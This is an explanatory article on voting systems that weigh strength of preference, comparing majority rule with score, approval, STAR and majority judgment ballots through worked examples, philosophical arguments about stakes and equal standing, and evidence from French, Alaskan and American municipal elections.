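# Voting systems that count strength of preference: score voting, vote budgets, quadratic voting and payment mechanisms

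## Why does majority rule ignore how much people care?

Majority rule is the most common way for a group to choose between two options. Each person casts one vote, all votes count equally, and the option with more votes wins. The ballot records which option a voter prefers but not her *intensity*, meaning how much she cares which one wins, so a voter who barely cares counts as much as one who cares a great deal. Economists and political theorists have proposed several systems that take intensity into account: voters score the options, spread a budget of votes over a series of decisions, buy votes at a price that rises with each additional vote, or pay for the effect they have on everyone else. An election with five voters is enough to show the problem that all these systems are meant to fix.

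Suppose five people with equal incomes vote on a proposal. If it passes, three of them each gain something worth 10 dollars and the other two each lose something worth 20. The proposal passes 3 to 2. The winners gain 30 dollars in total and the losers lose 40, so the group as a whole is 10 dollars worse off.

The ballots could not show this because they recorded only *ordinal* information, which is the order in which each voter ranks passing and failing. The 10s and 20s are *cardinal* information, which is how much each voter cares. A voter's *value* is what it is worth to her that her side wins, here 10 dollars for each supporter and 20 for each opponent. (Equal incomes matter because a millionaire might pay 20 dollars to avoid a mild annoyance.) The *efficient outcome* is the option with the greatest total value across all voters. Here that is rejection, by 40 dollars to 30.

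In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) describe a town where 10,000 residents value a new park at 100 dollars each and 11,000 would each be 2 dollars worse off with it. The majority blocks the park, although it would have left the town 978,000 dollars better off. Such losses may not even out over many votes, even if people take turns at losing. Posner and Weyl also imagine a series of projects that each give two people 100 dollars apiece and cost a third person 300. Every project passes 2 to 1. If the three take turns at losing, then after three projects each has gained 200 dollars and lost 300, leaving everyone 100 dollars worse off.

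It is hard to establish how often real majorities go wrong like this, because ordinary elections don't record how strongly voters feel. Casella and Sanchez measured this in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*. In 2016 they recruited 647 Californians, asked how they would vote on four propositions then being prepared for the state ballot, and had each person divide 100 points among the four by importance. In one half of the sample, the side with more voters also had more points on every proposition. In the other half, the only exception was a proposal to make police check immigration status, which lost by 129 votes to 125 although its supporters had put more points on it. Casella and Sanchez then resampled each half 10,000 times. On average, majority voting achieved 94 per cent of a perfectly efficient rule's gain over tossing coins in one half, and 71 per cent in the other. The points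 are a rough measure, because everybody had 100 of them, so a person who cared deeply about all four propositions looks the same as one who cared about none. But on these questions, at least, the side with more voters usually cared more in total as well.

### What majority rule gets right

Groups have reasons to accept the exceptions. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, for two options, majority rule is the only rule that always gives a result (counting a tie as a result), treats all voters alike, favours neither option, and lets one voter's change of mind break a tie. This is a strong argument for majority rule, but it assumes that voters can mark only for, against or indifferent. The theorem identifies the best way to use ordinal ballots and leaves open whether a group should collect more information, such as how much voters care.

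Majority rule between two options is also *strategyproof*, which means that no voter can gain by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others do. A supporter who votes no can only hurt her own side. In the 3–2 vote, each supporter is *pivotal*, meaning that her ballot changes the outcome. If any one of them had voted no, the proposal would have failed and she would have missed out on 10 dollars. Neither opponent is pivotal, since switching would only make the vote 4 to 1. The five honest votes therefore form an *equilibrium*, a set of voting strategies in which no voter can gain by changing only her own.

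Strategyproofness is a guarantee only about voters who act individually and under their own names. Suppose an opponent pays a supporter 12 dollars to switch, and the proposal fails. She gives up a benefit worth 10 dollars and he avoids a loss of 20, so both gain. This is *collusion*, coordination among voters to gain influence that the rule's designers did not intend them to have. In this case it produces the efficient outcome, although the other two supporters lose. The opponent could instead register under two extra names and defeat the proposal 4 to 3. Extra accounts run by one participant posing as several people are called *sybil identities*. Both tactics are possible under majority rule, but some of the systems that count intensity are considerably more vulnerable to them.

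### Dahl's intensity problem

The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the classic statement of the problem in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), where he asked what should happen when a minority passionately wants one thing and a majority wants the opposite but barely cares. He wrote that a person might think majority rule reasonable when feelings are about equal, yet find it "intolerable" when a bare majority slightly prefers one option and a bare minority very strongly prefers the other. He added that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation." *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) quotes the passage and complains that Dahl gave no ethical reason for the exception and fell back on the value of stability. It also quotes the theorist Henry Mayo, who granted in 1960 that, put in such artificial terms, it would offend common sense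 and fair play for a lukewarm 50 per cent plus one to overrule the passionate remainder. But Mayo thought the case would not arise, except possibly with permanent or alienated minorities. Whether intensity deserves any weight at all is a contested moral question.

Kendall and Carey introduce the subject with a dinner party at which Mr. and Mrs. Jones and Mr. and Mrs. Smith are deciding whether to play bridge, go to the movies, listen to chamber music on the radio or sit and chat. Three of them have preferences but don't much care. Mr. Smith strongly prefers to chat, because he is too tired for bridge or an outing and has had chamber music on all afternoon while working. He would go along with anything else only grudgingly. Kendall and Carey observe that some theorists find this case easy. They think Smith should have his way, even if the other three all want the same thing, because that is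 fairer and less likely to end in a quarrel.

Even Kendall and Carey don't accept that strong feelings should prevail just because they are strong. The party also has advantages that an electorate of millions of strangers lacks. The Joneses can see that Smith is tired, they presumably want to stay friends with him, and they would stop believing him if he pleaded exhaustion every week.

As Casella and Sanchez summarise him, Dahl thought an intense minority should prevail only if it really is intense and the majority really is indifferent, and he doubted that any realistic provision could ensure this. Intensity is hard to observe, it is hard to decide when an exception to majority rule should apply, and the American constitution's rules serve other purposes. According to the graduate students' notes in Wikisum's *Dahl*, he considered the Senate, where every state has equal representation, and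 the courts' power to strike down laws, and found a solution in neither. The Senate gives extra weight to people in small states, who don't necessarily care more. A court that strikes down a law gives the losing side what it wanted whether or not that side felt strongly. Dahl thought American minorities were protected by a broad agreement on basic values, which kept most outrageous options from reaching a vote.

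A supermajority requirement does no better. If the five voters needed a two-thirds majority, the proposal would fail, which is the efficient outcome. But if the values were swapped, so that three voters gained 20 dollars each and two lost 10 each, the same requirement would block a proposal that brings the group a net 40 dollars. Posner and Weyl argue that traditional safeguards in general give minorities too little power or too much, and that none adjusts that power to how much the minority has at stake in a given decision.

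### How strong feelings get in anyway

Ordinary politics responds to strength of preference more than the vote count alone suggests, partly because voting takes time. Suppose the time each of the five voters would spend going to the polls is worth 12 dollars to them. The supporters, with 10 dollars each at stake, stay at home, while at least one opponent has reason to vote, so the proposal fails. But time is worth more to some people than to others. If the opponents have hourly jobs and would lose 25 dollars in wages by voting, they stay at home too, even though they have more at stake than the supporters. In a national election, one ballot is so unlikely to decide the result that habit and duty probably bring out more voters than any such calculation does.

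Lobbying also responds to stakes, but to the stake of each person or firm rather than the group's total. A tariff might bring ten firms $1 million each and cost ten million shoppers $2 each. Together the shoppers lose twice what the firms gain, but every firm will hire a lobbyist, while no shopper will write a letter over $2.

Legislators can also trade votes, each giving way on a bill she cares little about in return for help on one she cares about a lot. Suppose a second bill is worth 30 dollars to one of the three supporters. The two opponents would lose only 5 dollars each from it, so they agree to vote for it if she votes against the first proposal. All three come out ahead. But if the second bill costs the other two voters, who took no part in the trade, 30 dollars each, the group loses 40 dollars in total, compared with 10 dollars without the trade. Ordinary citizens mostly cannot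 trade votes, because a secret ballot makes it impossible to check that the other person kept the promise.

On issues such as gun control and abortion, American majorities have often lost to committed minorities. *Frustrated Majorities* (Hill 2022) argues that politicians who want only votes would sometimes side with the minority, so blaming special interests or the failings of voters, as many people do, is an incomplete explanation. People who care intensely about an issue vote on it, so a candidate who takes their side can count on their support, but she gains almost nothing by agreeing with people who care little, because they decide on party or personality. One member of Congress told the political scientist Richard Fenno that not one voter in 20,000 knew his voting record, except on the one thing that affected that voter.

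The candidate still has to find out who cares. *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* (Hill 2022) models this with two candidates and three voters, two of whom hold the majority view. Getting her preferred policy is worth 1 to a mild voter and more than 2 to an intense one, so a single intense dissenter can outweigh two mild opponents. The candidates know what each voter wants but not how badly. Before they announce their platforms, each voter may give up money or time, for example by donating or volunteering, and the candidates watch. This tells them who cares, because only an intense voter will find the sacrifice worthwhile. In one equilibrium only intense members of the minority act, while in another intense voters on both sides do. In all three equilibria that Hill studies, the candidates propose the minority's policy when the minority cares enough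 more than the majority, and if the minority's feelings are strong enough, the electorate as a whole is better off.

Signals like these use up time and money, though. Suppose that in the five-voter case each opponent must put in 12 dollars' worth of effort to prove that she has more than 10 dollars at stake. Both do, and the proposal fails, but the group has put in 24 dollars' worth of effort to avoid a loss of 10 dollars.

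Goidel, Davis and Gåddie (2023), in *Frustrated Majorities*, a review of Hill's book, found the model well built but doubted how far it applied. Candidates often misjudge what voters want, perhaps because they infer it from the same letters and donations that are supposed to reveal intensity, and people prefer writing to politicians of their own party. The reviewers also asked whether a campaign contribution is as much of a burden as an email, and what to conclude about people who cannot bear the burden at all. The last question seems the most damaging, because a candidate who receives a hundred-dollar cheque cannot tell from it whether the donor made a sacrifice or barely noticed the expense.

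The side that pushes harder is not necessarily the side that cares more. Eliaz, Ray and Razin (2007) modelled a group choosing between two alternatives, whose members have private values and may declare themselves neutral to avoid a disagreement. There is always an equilibrium in which the majority pushes harder. Under general conditions, if the group is large enough, there is also an equilibrium in which the minority pushes harder, and this more than offsets its smaller numbers.

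### Why a group cannot simply ask

These channels would matter less if people's intensity were visible, or if they could be relied on to report it. In ancient Sparta, Posner and Weyl recount, the assembly voted by shouting, and judges shut in a nearby house, who could hear the crowd but not see it, decided which shout was louder. A minority that was not too small could drown out a half-hearted majority, whether it felt strongly or merely wanted to win. Posner and Weyl suspect that some people were honest because they had to shout in front of others who might see through them, a restraint that a written ballot removes.

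If stronger preferences count for more, everyone has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the five voters each write down a dollar figure and the side with the larger total wins. If all are honest, the proposal fails by 40 to 30. But a supporter who writes 25 instead of 10 raises her side's total to 45, so the proposal passes and she is 10 dollars better off. An opponent can respond by writing 40, and no set of figures is an equilibrium, because someone on the losing side can always write a larger one. With a cap of 100, everyone has reason to write 100, and the proposal passes by 300 to 200, as it did under majority rule.

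## Should people who care more have more say?

Even if every voter honestly reported what each outcome was worth to her, and everyone had the same wealth, it wouldn't be obvious that people who care more should have more influence. Two imaginary towns, each with 100 voters, help to test the arguments.

The first town is voting on whether to add ramps to its public buildings. Ten residents use wheelchairs, and each would be 500 dollars better off with the ramps, after paying their share of the cost. The other ninety would each be 20 dollars worse off. Under majority rule, the ramps lose by 90 votes to 10, although the ten would gain 5,000 dollars in total and the rest would lose 1,800.

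The second town is voting on whether to ban drinking at home. Twenty zealots cannot bear their neighbours drinking, and a ban would be worth 500 dollars to each of them. The other eighty residents like a glass of wine in the evening, and a ban would leave each of them 100 dollars worse off. Majority rule rejects the ban by 80 to 20. If votes were weighted by these dollar amounts, the ban would pass by 10,000 to 8,000.

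Most people would probably want the first town to build its ramps and the second not to ban drinking. Counting strength of preference would lead to both the ramps and the ban, while majority rule would lead to neither. A good argument for giving more say to people who care more should therefore support the ramps without supporting the ban.

### The argument from total welfare

Utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. They would therefore want each person's influence to match what she stands to gain or lose, because the side with more at stake in total would then always win. In 1953 the economist John Harsanyi suggested thinking about such totals by asking what an observer would choose if she had an equal chance of being any member of the society. In the first town she would have a 10 per cent chance of gaining 500 dollars and a 90 per cent chance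 of losing 20, an average gain of 32 dollars, so she would choose the ramps.

Unfortunately, she would choose the ban too, because a 20 per cent chance of gaining 500 dollars and an 80 per cent chance of losing 100 give an average gain of 20. A utilitarian might answer that the ban does harm the residents have overlooked, since people who have seen one private habit outlawed will worry about the next, or might refuse to count wishes about how other people live. But a ballot records how strong a wish is, not the reason for it, so somebody would have to sort the wishes before counting them.

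Honest dollar figures are also an imperfect measure of well-being, even among people with equal wealth. A wheelchair user who spends much of her money on equipment and care has less left for ramps than her neighbour, so her figure of 500 dollars may understate how much the ramps would help her.

### How much is at stake, and how much people mind

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose a principle in *Democracy and Proportionality* that does distinguish the two towns: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." A person's *stake* is how much the decision affects her interests, by which they mean how well her life goes and not just how much money she has. Her *felt intensity* is how strongly she feels about the decision. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that strong feelings alone do not entitle anyone to more power.

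In the first town, the people with the strongest feelings also have the most at stake. The wheelchair users care about ramps because they cannot get into the library without them. In the second town, the zealots have the strongest feelings, but a ban would change little in their lives except their peace of mind, whereas the drinkers would have to change what they do in their own homes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think human rights typically cover matters in which only one person has a stake, such as her thoughts, her movements and her body. Letting other people decide these things violates proportionality. On this view, the second town should not vote on a ban unless drinking at home harms somebody else.

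The principle fits much existing practice. A town runs its own affairs without asking the whole country because outsiders have little at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that every election has given outsiders a weight of zero. They accept equal votes in national elections, where they think citizens' stakes are roughly equal. They also appeal to autonomy, arguing that if everyone had an equal vote on everything, people would have equal but little control over their own lives.

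They also prove a theorem about choices between any two options. It applies a function *f* to how well off each person would be under each option. The function rises more slowly at higher levels, so a given change counts for more for someone who is badly off. Each person's vote then has a weight equal to the difference in *f* between the two options. If everyone votes for the option that is better for her, the option with the larger total of *f* across all voters always wins, because each supporter's weight is her gain in *f* and each opponent's is her loss. Since every option has a single total, the group can never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as it sometimes can under majority rule.

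For example, suppose a more expensive set of ramps would raise each of the ten wheelchair users from 36 to 49 on some scale of well-being, and lower each of the other ninety people from 100 to 98. The gains add up to 130 and the losses to 180, so a utilitarian would reject the ramps. But if *f* is the square root, each wheelchair user's vote has a weight of 1, because the square root of their well-being rises from 6 to 7, and each other person's vote has a weight of about 0.1. The ramps win by 10 to about 9.

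Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote is still needed when the stakes are known this precisely, because knowing how much a decision matters to a person doesn't reveal which option she prefers. A council could know that getting into the library matters a great deal to wheelchair users without knowing whether they want ramps or lifts. Once the council has fixed the weights, nobody can gain by voting dishonestly, but people would have good reason to exaggerate their stakes while it was fixing them.

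The council would also have to decide what counts as a stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would base that decision on a theory of justice, preferably a liberal egalitarian one. A zealot might object that living among drinkers ruins her life and corrupts her children, and that the council has adopted her opponents' idea of a good life. Brighouse and Fleurbaey grant that, in many theories of justice, a person's interests depend largely on her own view of what is best for her. The principle is weakest here, because residents who disagree about drinking can have the same disagreement about what counts as a stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer the principle as a guideline, not a method ready for use.

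Rating ballots, vote budgets and the sale of votes avoid this dispute by letting voters set their own weights. But those weights reflect how strongly voters feel, so the case for proportionality supports these methods only where feelings are a fair guide to what voters have at stake.

### The protections minorities have now

Another, more practical case for counting intensity rests on Posner and Weyl's complaint about the usual safeguards for minorities. Under a two-thirds rule, a minority of 32 per cent cannot stop a law that ruins it, while a minority of 34 per cent can stop one that barely affects it. The rule also hurts a minority that wants change. The ten wheelchair users need the votes of 41 neighbours under majority rule, but 57 under a two-thirds rule. In the United States, southern senators used the filibuster, which lets a minority block a bill by prolonging debate, to defeat civil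 rights legislation that most of the public supported.

Giving a minority extra votes creates a different problem. If each wheelchair user had ten votes, the ramps would pass by 100 to 90. But the ten could also outvote everyone else on the library's opening hours, which matter no more to them than to anyone else. Posner and Weyl describe the same problem in companies, where a shareholder with 51 per cent of the votes may be able to make the company overpay for another firm she owns. Brighouse and Fleurbaey avoid it by setting new weights for every decision, which requires much more measurement.

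Courts can protect a minority of any size. American courts generally strike down laws that burden historically vulnerable groups, such as racial minorities, unless the government has a very good justification, and presume most other laws are valid. Posner and Weyl object that this would work well only if every law either left minorities unharmed or simply robbed them. Most laws are somewhere in between. A zoning law may improve a neighbourhood for most of its residents but drive out a few poor tenants, and a judge has no good way to tell whether the benefit justifies the burden.

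In the second town, though, the drinkers need a blunt rule such as a right to drink at home, which protects them whether there are twenty zealots or sixty, and however strongly the zealots feel. Counting strength of preference might help with decisions about ramps and zoning, but it would be a poor substitute for a right like this.

### Equal votes and equal standing

Some people would object to giving the wheelchair users more say even if it led to better decisions, because they think equal votes express the equal standing of citizens. *Authority, Equality and Democracy* argues that a political authority's legitimacy depends partly on fairness, and that fairness requires political power to be distributed equally. Similarly, if two people own a boat together and one says she should decide where it goes because she loves sailing more, the other can reply that he owns half of it.

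Philosophers who criticise the sale of votes have turned this thought into a requirement of legitimacy. They argue that citizens should be consulted on major public decisions and have an equal opportunity to influence the result. In their example, two countries go to war for equally good reasons, one by a democratic decision and the other on the orders of an authoritarian government. Neither decision is more efficient, since both are the same, but citizens of the second country can complain that nobody consulted them.

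Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that equal respect supports their own principle. They think that when stakes are blatantly unequal, equal votes disrespect people with a great deal to lose by putting them under the control of people who are barely concerned. The ten wheelchair users could reasonably feel disrespected by a rule that lets the ninety decide for them.

In *Political Quality*, Estlund questions whether respect requires equal influence. One of the writers he criticises is Harry Brighouse, who argued in 1996 for equal access to political influence. Estlund points out that deciding by coin toss would give everyone equal influence, but we would not be satisfied with it. He also knows of no democratic theorist who regrets that people who offer good reasons have more influence than people who don't, so he concludes that unequal influence cannot be disrespectful in itself. His argument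 gives only limited support to counting intensity. He still wants everyone to have equal voting rights in law, and he would tolerate unequal influence because it can bring more discussion and better decisions, not because some people care more.

The legitimacy requirement is also narrower than it first appears, because equal opportunity satisfies it. If votes are for sale and one of two equally wealthy neighbours buys more, the other has no complaint, because he could have bought just as many at the same sacrifice. If he is much poorer, he does have a complaint, even if the outcome is efficient. The objection therefore applies to selling votes for money in an unequal society, but not to giving everyone the same budget of votes to spread over several decisions. Similarly, two people who own a boat and a cabin together can agree that one will use the boat more and the other the cabin more,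 without either giving up an equal claim. Weights set by a council are harder to defend, since the ninety could not obtain extra votes on the ramps however much they cared.

Requiring equal influence over each decision, and not just an equal opportunity to influence it, would rule out every system that counts strength of preference. But it would also make an ordinary election illegitimate whenever some people chose not to vote.

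Ober (2017) draws on ancient Greek democracy for another defence of equal votes in *Equality, legitimacy, interests, and preferences*. According to his critics, he argues that citizens have equal interests in some public goods (benefits that everyone shares), such as national defence, so there would be no differences in intensity to count on those questions. If he is right, the objection applies to every system that counts intensity, but only on those questions. But even defence matters differently to a pacifist, a family living near the border and a soldier's mother. And if interests really were equal, honest voters would all have the same weight, so the result would be the same as under majority rule.

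Ober also warns that abandoning equal respect could lead to civil strife. But Posner and Weyl note that majority rule can lead to strife too, because people who keep losing on the things they care about most have strong reasons to rebel or secede. They also describe trouble with equal votes in Athens, where the Assembly condemned several generals to death for failing to rescue survivors after a naval battle, then decided that a storm had prevented the rescue and condemned the generals' accusers. After losing the war, the city gave a court the power to strike down the Assembly's decrees.

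### Fanatics and people who have given up

Counting intensity gives more say to people who care strongly about other people's private conduct. This objection applies to every system in which voters set their own weights. But majority rule also lets people interfere in private conduct, even when they care little about it. Suppose the second town had sixty zealots, to whom the ban was worth only 50 dollars each, and forty drinkers who would each lose 100. Majority rule would pass the ban by 60 to 40, while counting intensity would reject it by 4,000 dollars to 3,000. Neither rule reliably protects private conduct, so the safest course is to keep it off the ballot. An equal budget of votes at least makes fanatics choose, because votes they use against their neighbours' wine can't be used on the school or the hospital.

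The opposite problem is that people who have gone without something for a long time may stop wanting it. Philosophers call the results *adaptive preferences*. If the wheelchair users had given up on the library years ago, they might honestly say that ramps were worth only 100 dollars to each of them, and the ramps would lose by 1,800 to 1,000. Brighouse and Fleurbaey call such cases particularly difficult, and mention women who support decisions that confirm their own domination. A council that measured stakes could correct for this, but it would have to tell people they needed things they said they could do without.

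Majority rule would not have produced the ramps either, but it does better when the people who have lowered their expectations are in the majority. Suppose sixty tenants have come to expect so little that each values a repair law at $10, while the law would cost each of forty landlords $20. The law passes under majority rule but fails if strength of preference counts, because the landlords' total loss of $800 exceeds the tenants' total gain of $600.

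If voters pay in money, a person who has learned to want little of anything will buy few votes and so have less say on every issue. With an equal budget to spend only on votes, she can cast as many votes as anyone else.

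## Do rating ballots capture strength of preference?

A rating ballot asks voters how good each option is. In *score voting*, or range voting, each voter gives every option a number on a fixed scale, say from 0 to 5, and the option with the highest total wins. *Approval voting* uses a scale with only two steps. Voters mark every candidate they approve of, and the candidate with the most marks wins. *STAR voting* (Score Then Automatic Runoff) adds a second stage to a 0-to-5 ballot. Ballotpedia's *STAR voting* explains that the two candidates with the highest totals become finalists, and each ballot then counts as one full vote for the finalist it rates higher. *Majority judgment* uses words such as Good and Poor instead of numbers, and elects the candidate with the best median grade, which is the middle one when a candidate's grades are listed from best to worst.

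### Two options

Score voting between two options has the same result as the capped dollar figures in the five-voter example. If each voter honestly gives her side one point for every 5 dollars she has at stake, the proposal fails by 8 points to 6. But every voter has reason to give her side the full 5 points, and the proposal then passes by 15 to 10, which is the original 3–2 majority multiplied by five.

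When there are only two options, a voter can never hurt her side's chances by giving it the top score and the other side 0. Doing so also doesn't limit the scores she can give on other questions, whereas using points from a limited budget would leave her with fewer for those questions. Some people will fill in the ballot this way without meaning to exaggerate, because they take the top score to mean "the one I want".

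Approval voting gives the same result if each voter marks only the option she prefers. STAR gives that result even if everyone scores honestly, because both options go to the runoff. In the runoff, a voter who scored passing one point above failing counts as much as a voter who scored failing five points above passing.

### A compromise candidate

Rating ballots are more useful when there are three or more candidates. If voters can name only one, similar candidates split their supporters between them. Laraki (2022), in *Electoral reform*, gives the example of the French presidential election of 2002. Polls predicted that the Socialist Lionel Jospin would beat Jacques Chirac in the second round, but Jospin came third in the first round and was eliminated. He won 16.18 per cent of the vote, just behind the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen with 16.86 per cent, while several minor left-wing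 candidates also took votes. With a rating ballot, the minor candidates' supporters could have given Jospin a good score as well.

The difficulty is deciding how good. Imagine 100 voters and three candidates, with these honest scores:

| Voters | Left candidate | Centrist | Right candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 on the left | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 40 on the right | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 15 in the centre | 1 | 5 | 0 |
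| Total points | 240 | 330 | 200 |

The centrist wins. But if the left voters learn from a poll that he is their favourite's main rival, they can cut his score from 3 to 0, which leaves him with 195 points, and their own candidate wins. If the right voters see this coming, they can raise the centrist to 5, as if they liked him as much as their own candidate. He then wins with 275 points. The worst mistake for the right voters would be to cut the centrist to 0 as well, because the left candidate, whom they like least, would then win.

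Suppose a left voter's honest ratings are 5 for her favourite, 3 for the centrist and 0 for the right candidate. Each point she gives the centrist could help him beat the right candidate, a gain of 3 for her, or beat her favourite, a loss of 2. So she should give him points if three times the chance that he is nearly tied with the right candidate is more than twice the chance that he is nearly tied with her favourite. In a large electorate this comparison is practically the same for every point, so if one point is worth giving, all five are, and her honest 3 is never better than both 0 and 5. A voter who wants the best result will therefore use only the top and bottom of the scale, which turns score voting into approval voting.

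She faces the same decision under approval voting. If everyone on the left and right marks the centrist as well as their favourite, he gets 100 marks and wins. If they mark only their favourites, he gets 15 and the left candidate wins with 45. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023) examines a real race of this kind, for a seat in Congress. Nick Begich would have beaten either of his rivals, Mary Peltola and Sarah Palin, one-on-one, but Peltola won under Alaska's ranked ballot. She would also have won under approval voting if everyone had marked only one name. Based on voting in the two American cities that used approval voting, the paper judges it unlikely that enough Alaskans would have marked a second name to change the winner.

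STAR gives voters a reason to score their first and second choices differently, because a ballot that scores both finalists equally has no effect on the runoff. With the honest scores, the centrist and the left candidate are the finalists, and the centrist wins by 55 votes to 45. The left voters can still elect their own candidate by cutting the centrist's score to 0, which puts him behind the right candidate and out of the runoff. But the right voters can keep him in the runoff by giving him a 4 instead of a 5, and their ballots will still support their own candidate if the two meet there. The size of a voter's preference between the finalists matters only if the runoff is tied. The *STAR Voting Technical Specifications V1.3* then gives the win to the finalist with the higher score, if possible.

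### Majority judgment

The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki devised majority judgment partly to make exaggeration less useful. Sports judges often drop the highest and lowest marks before averaging the rest, to limit the effect of one biased judge. Laraki describes majority judgment as dropping the highest and lowest marks repeatedly until only the middle is left.

One version of the ballot has six grades: Excellent, Very Good, Good, Acceptable, Poor and Inadequate. A candidate's *majority grade* is the highest grade for which more than half the voters gave the candidate that grade or a better one. If we convert the scores in the table to grades, from Excellent for 5 down to Inadequate for 0, the centrist's majority grade is Good, the left candidate's is Poor and the right candidate's is Inadequate.

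If the 45 left voters grade the centrist Inadequate, the other 55 still grade him Good or better, so his majority grade stays Good and he still wins. The same tactic defeated him under score voting and STAR. The left voters can't help their own candidate either. They already grade her Excellent, and even a higher grade wouldn't help, because raising a grade that is already above the median doesn't change the median. Under score voting, by contrast, every extra point raises a candidate's total.

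With so few grades, ties are common. To break a tie between two candidates, majority judgment counts the voters who graded each candidate above the shared majority grade and those who graded each below it. If the largest of these four groups gave a candidate a higher grade, that candidate wins, and if it gave a lower one, that candidate loses. In a poll of the French presidential election of 2012, with 737 ballots, François Hollande and the centrist François Bayrou both had a majority grade of Good. For Hollande, 45.05 per cent of voters gave a higher grade and 43.28 per cent a lower one. For Bayrou, the figures were 34.06 and 40.71 per cent. The largest group was the voters who graded Hollande above Good, so he came first.

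Balinski and Laraki (2017), in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, go further and challenge majority rule even between two candidates. Laraki illustrates the point with this electorate:

| Share of voters | 10% | 30% | 36% | 24% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade for A | Excellent | Excellent | Acceptable | Inadequate |
| Grade for B | Acceptable | Inadequate | Excellent | Acceptable |

Sixty per cent of the voters prefer B, but A has more Excellents (40 per cent to 36) and fewer Inadequates (24 per cent to 30). Laraki calls B's victory under majority rule the *domination paradox*. Majority judgment elects A. Both candidates have a majority grade of Acceptable, and the largest group grading either candidate above or below that is the 40 per cent who grade A above it, which breaks the tie in A's favour. Most of A's supporters grade B two grades lower, while B's supporters grade A only one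 grade lower. In this sense, majority judgment meets Dahl's demand, as *Majority Judgment vs Majority Rule* puts it, that an apathetic majority should not always defeat an intense minority.

A's victory is easily overturned, though. The last group of voters graded B Acceptable, which is B's majority grade, so they can help B by exaggerating. If voters making up 5 per cent of the electorate raise B from Acceptable to Excellent, 41 per cent then grade B above Acceptable and B wins. If all of B's supporters grade B Excellent and A Inadequate, the result is the same as under majority rule.

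Honest grades don't always help an intense minority either. In the five-voter example, the supporters might grade passing Good and failing Acceptable, while the opponents grade failing Excellent and passing Inadequate. Passing then has a majority grade of Good and failing has a majority grade of Acceptable, so the proposal passes. It would fail only if the supporters cared so little that, for example, they graded both options Good and left the decision to the tie-break.

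### Objections to the median

Critics object that under majority judgment a candidate can lose even if most voters prefer him to each of his rivals. Balinski and Laraki (2020), in *Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting*, call this a good property, because always electing such a candidate means accepting the domination paradox. That is a reasonable answer if the grades mean roughly the same to everyone. If A's supporters are just generous graders, we learn little from the extra Excellents. Laraki replies that rankings and other ballots are even harder to compare between voters, since a voter may rank a candidate first whether she thinks him excellent or mediocre. This seems right, but grades could be easier to compare than ranks and still not be comparable enough to justify overruling 60 per cent of the voters.

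Extra supporters can also make a candidate lose. Suppose three voters grade A Good, Good and Poor, and grade B Very Good, Acceptable and Poor. A wins because A's middle grade is Good and B's is Acceptable. Then two more voters grade A Excellent and B Very Good. A's middle grade is still Good, but B now has three Very Goods out of five, so B wins. The two new voters prefer A, so they would have got a better result by not voting.

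Laraki answers that this *no-show paradox* also occurs under every rule that always elects a candidate who would beat each rival one to one, so critics cannot demand that majority judgment both elect that candidate and avoid the paradox. He also says the paradox is less likely than a tie in an ordinary election. Adding up points avoids it, but he rejects that method as the most open to manipulation and heavily biased towards centrists. His first reply therefore works only against critics who want the one-to-one winner elected. Supporters of score voting have already given up that demand, so against them he needs the argument that the paradox is rare.

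For a group that wants to count intensity, the most serious objection is that the median ignores much of it. In the 2012 poll, Marine Le Pen came eighth out of ten under majority judgment because nearly half the voters graded her Inadequate. She finished behind Philippe Poutou, a far-left candidate whom slightly fewer voters graded Inadequate, even though 23 per cent of voters graded her Very Good or better and only 6 per cent graded him that highly. If the seven grades are worth from 0 to 6 points, Le Pen averages 1.7 and Poutou 1.0, and she comes fifth.

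Laraki defends the median by arguing that averages make sense only if every step on the scale is the same size, so that going from Poor to Fair is worth as much as going from Very Good to Excellent. Voters' grades may well not be evenly spaced, and the median needs only their order. But in this poll, scoring by points would have given the same top four in the same order, with Bayrou still second, so there is no sign of the bias towards centrists that Laraki fears.

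### How people fill in the ballots

If everyone exaggerated, nobody would use the middle of the scale. In the 2012 poll, 67 per cent of voters gave Bayrou one of the three middle grades out of seven, but they had nothing to gain by exaggerating because a poll doesn't elect anyone. The same is true of the field experiment in the town of Orsay, where Balinski and Laraki had voters grade the candidates alongside the first round of the 2007 presidential election. In *Election by Majority Judgment*, they present such experiments as evidence for the method, and Laraki reports that voters had no difficulty assigning grades. That is evidence that people can use the ballot, but not that they would grade honestly if the grades decided the election.

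A larger test came in January 2022, when about 400,000 people used majority judgment in the Primaire populaire, an unofficial primary meant to unite the French left behind one presidential candidate. According to Laraki, voters used every grade on the scale. The winner, Christiane Taubira, had a majority grade of Very Good, two others had Good, three had Acceptable and one had Inadequate. These voters had more reason to exaggerate than people answering a poll, but many evidently didn't go to the extremes. Still, several of the candidates had said they would ignore the result, and Taubira dropped out before the presidential election.

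In three binding public elections held by approval voting, voters approved fewer than two candidates on average. St. Louis, Missouri, uses approval voting in its mayoral primary, which sends the top two candidates to a general election. *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025), published by approval.vote, reports an average of 1.4 approvals across 34,945 ballots in the March 2025 primary, which had four candidates, and 67.2 per cent of voters approved only one. The average was about 1.6 in 2021, when Reason reported 69,607 votes on 44,538 ballots. In Fargo, North Dakota, it was 1.37 in the 2022 race for mayor, which had seven candidates, according to the Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting.

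An approval ballot with only one mark is hard to interpret. The voter may like none of the other candidates, or she may be withholding a mark that could help her favourite's rival. When opponents of approval voting polled people in Fargo after the 2020 election, 30 per cent of those who had marked only one name gave a strategic reason for doing so.

The St. Louis ballots fit the theory in one respect. Only 16 per cent of the people who approved Michael Butler, a distant third, approved nobody else. The figure was 61 per cent for the winner, Cara Spencer, and 58 per cent for Mayor Tishaura Jones, who came second. Someone whose favourite has no chance loses little by also approving one of the leaders, although some of Butler's approvals surely came from people who preferred Spencer or Jones and approved him as well.

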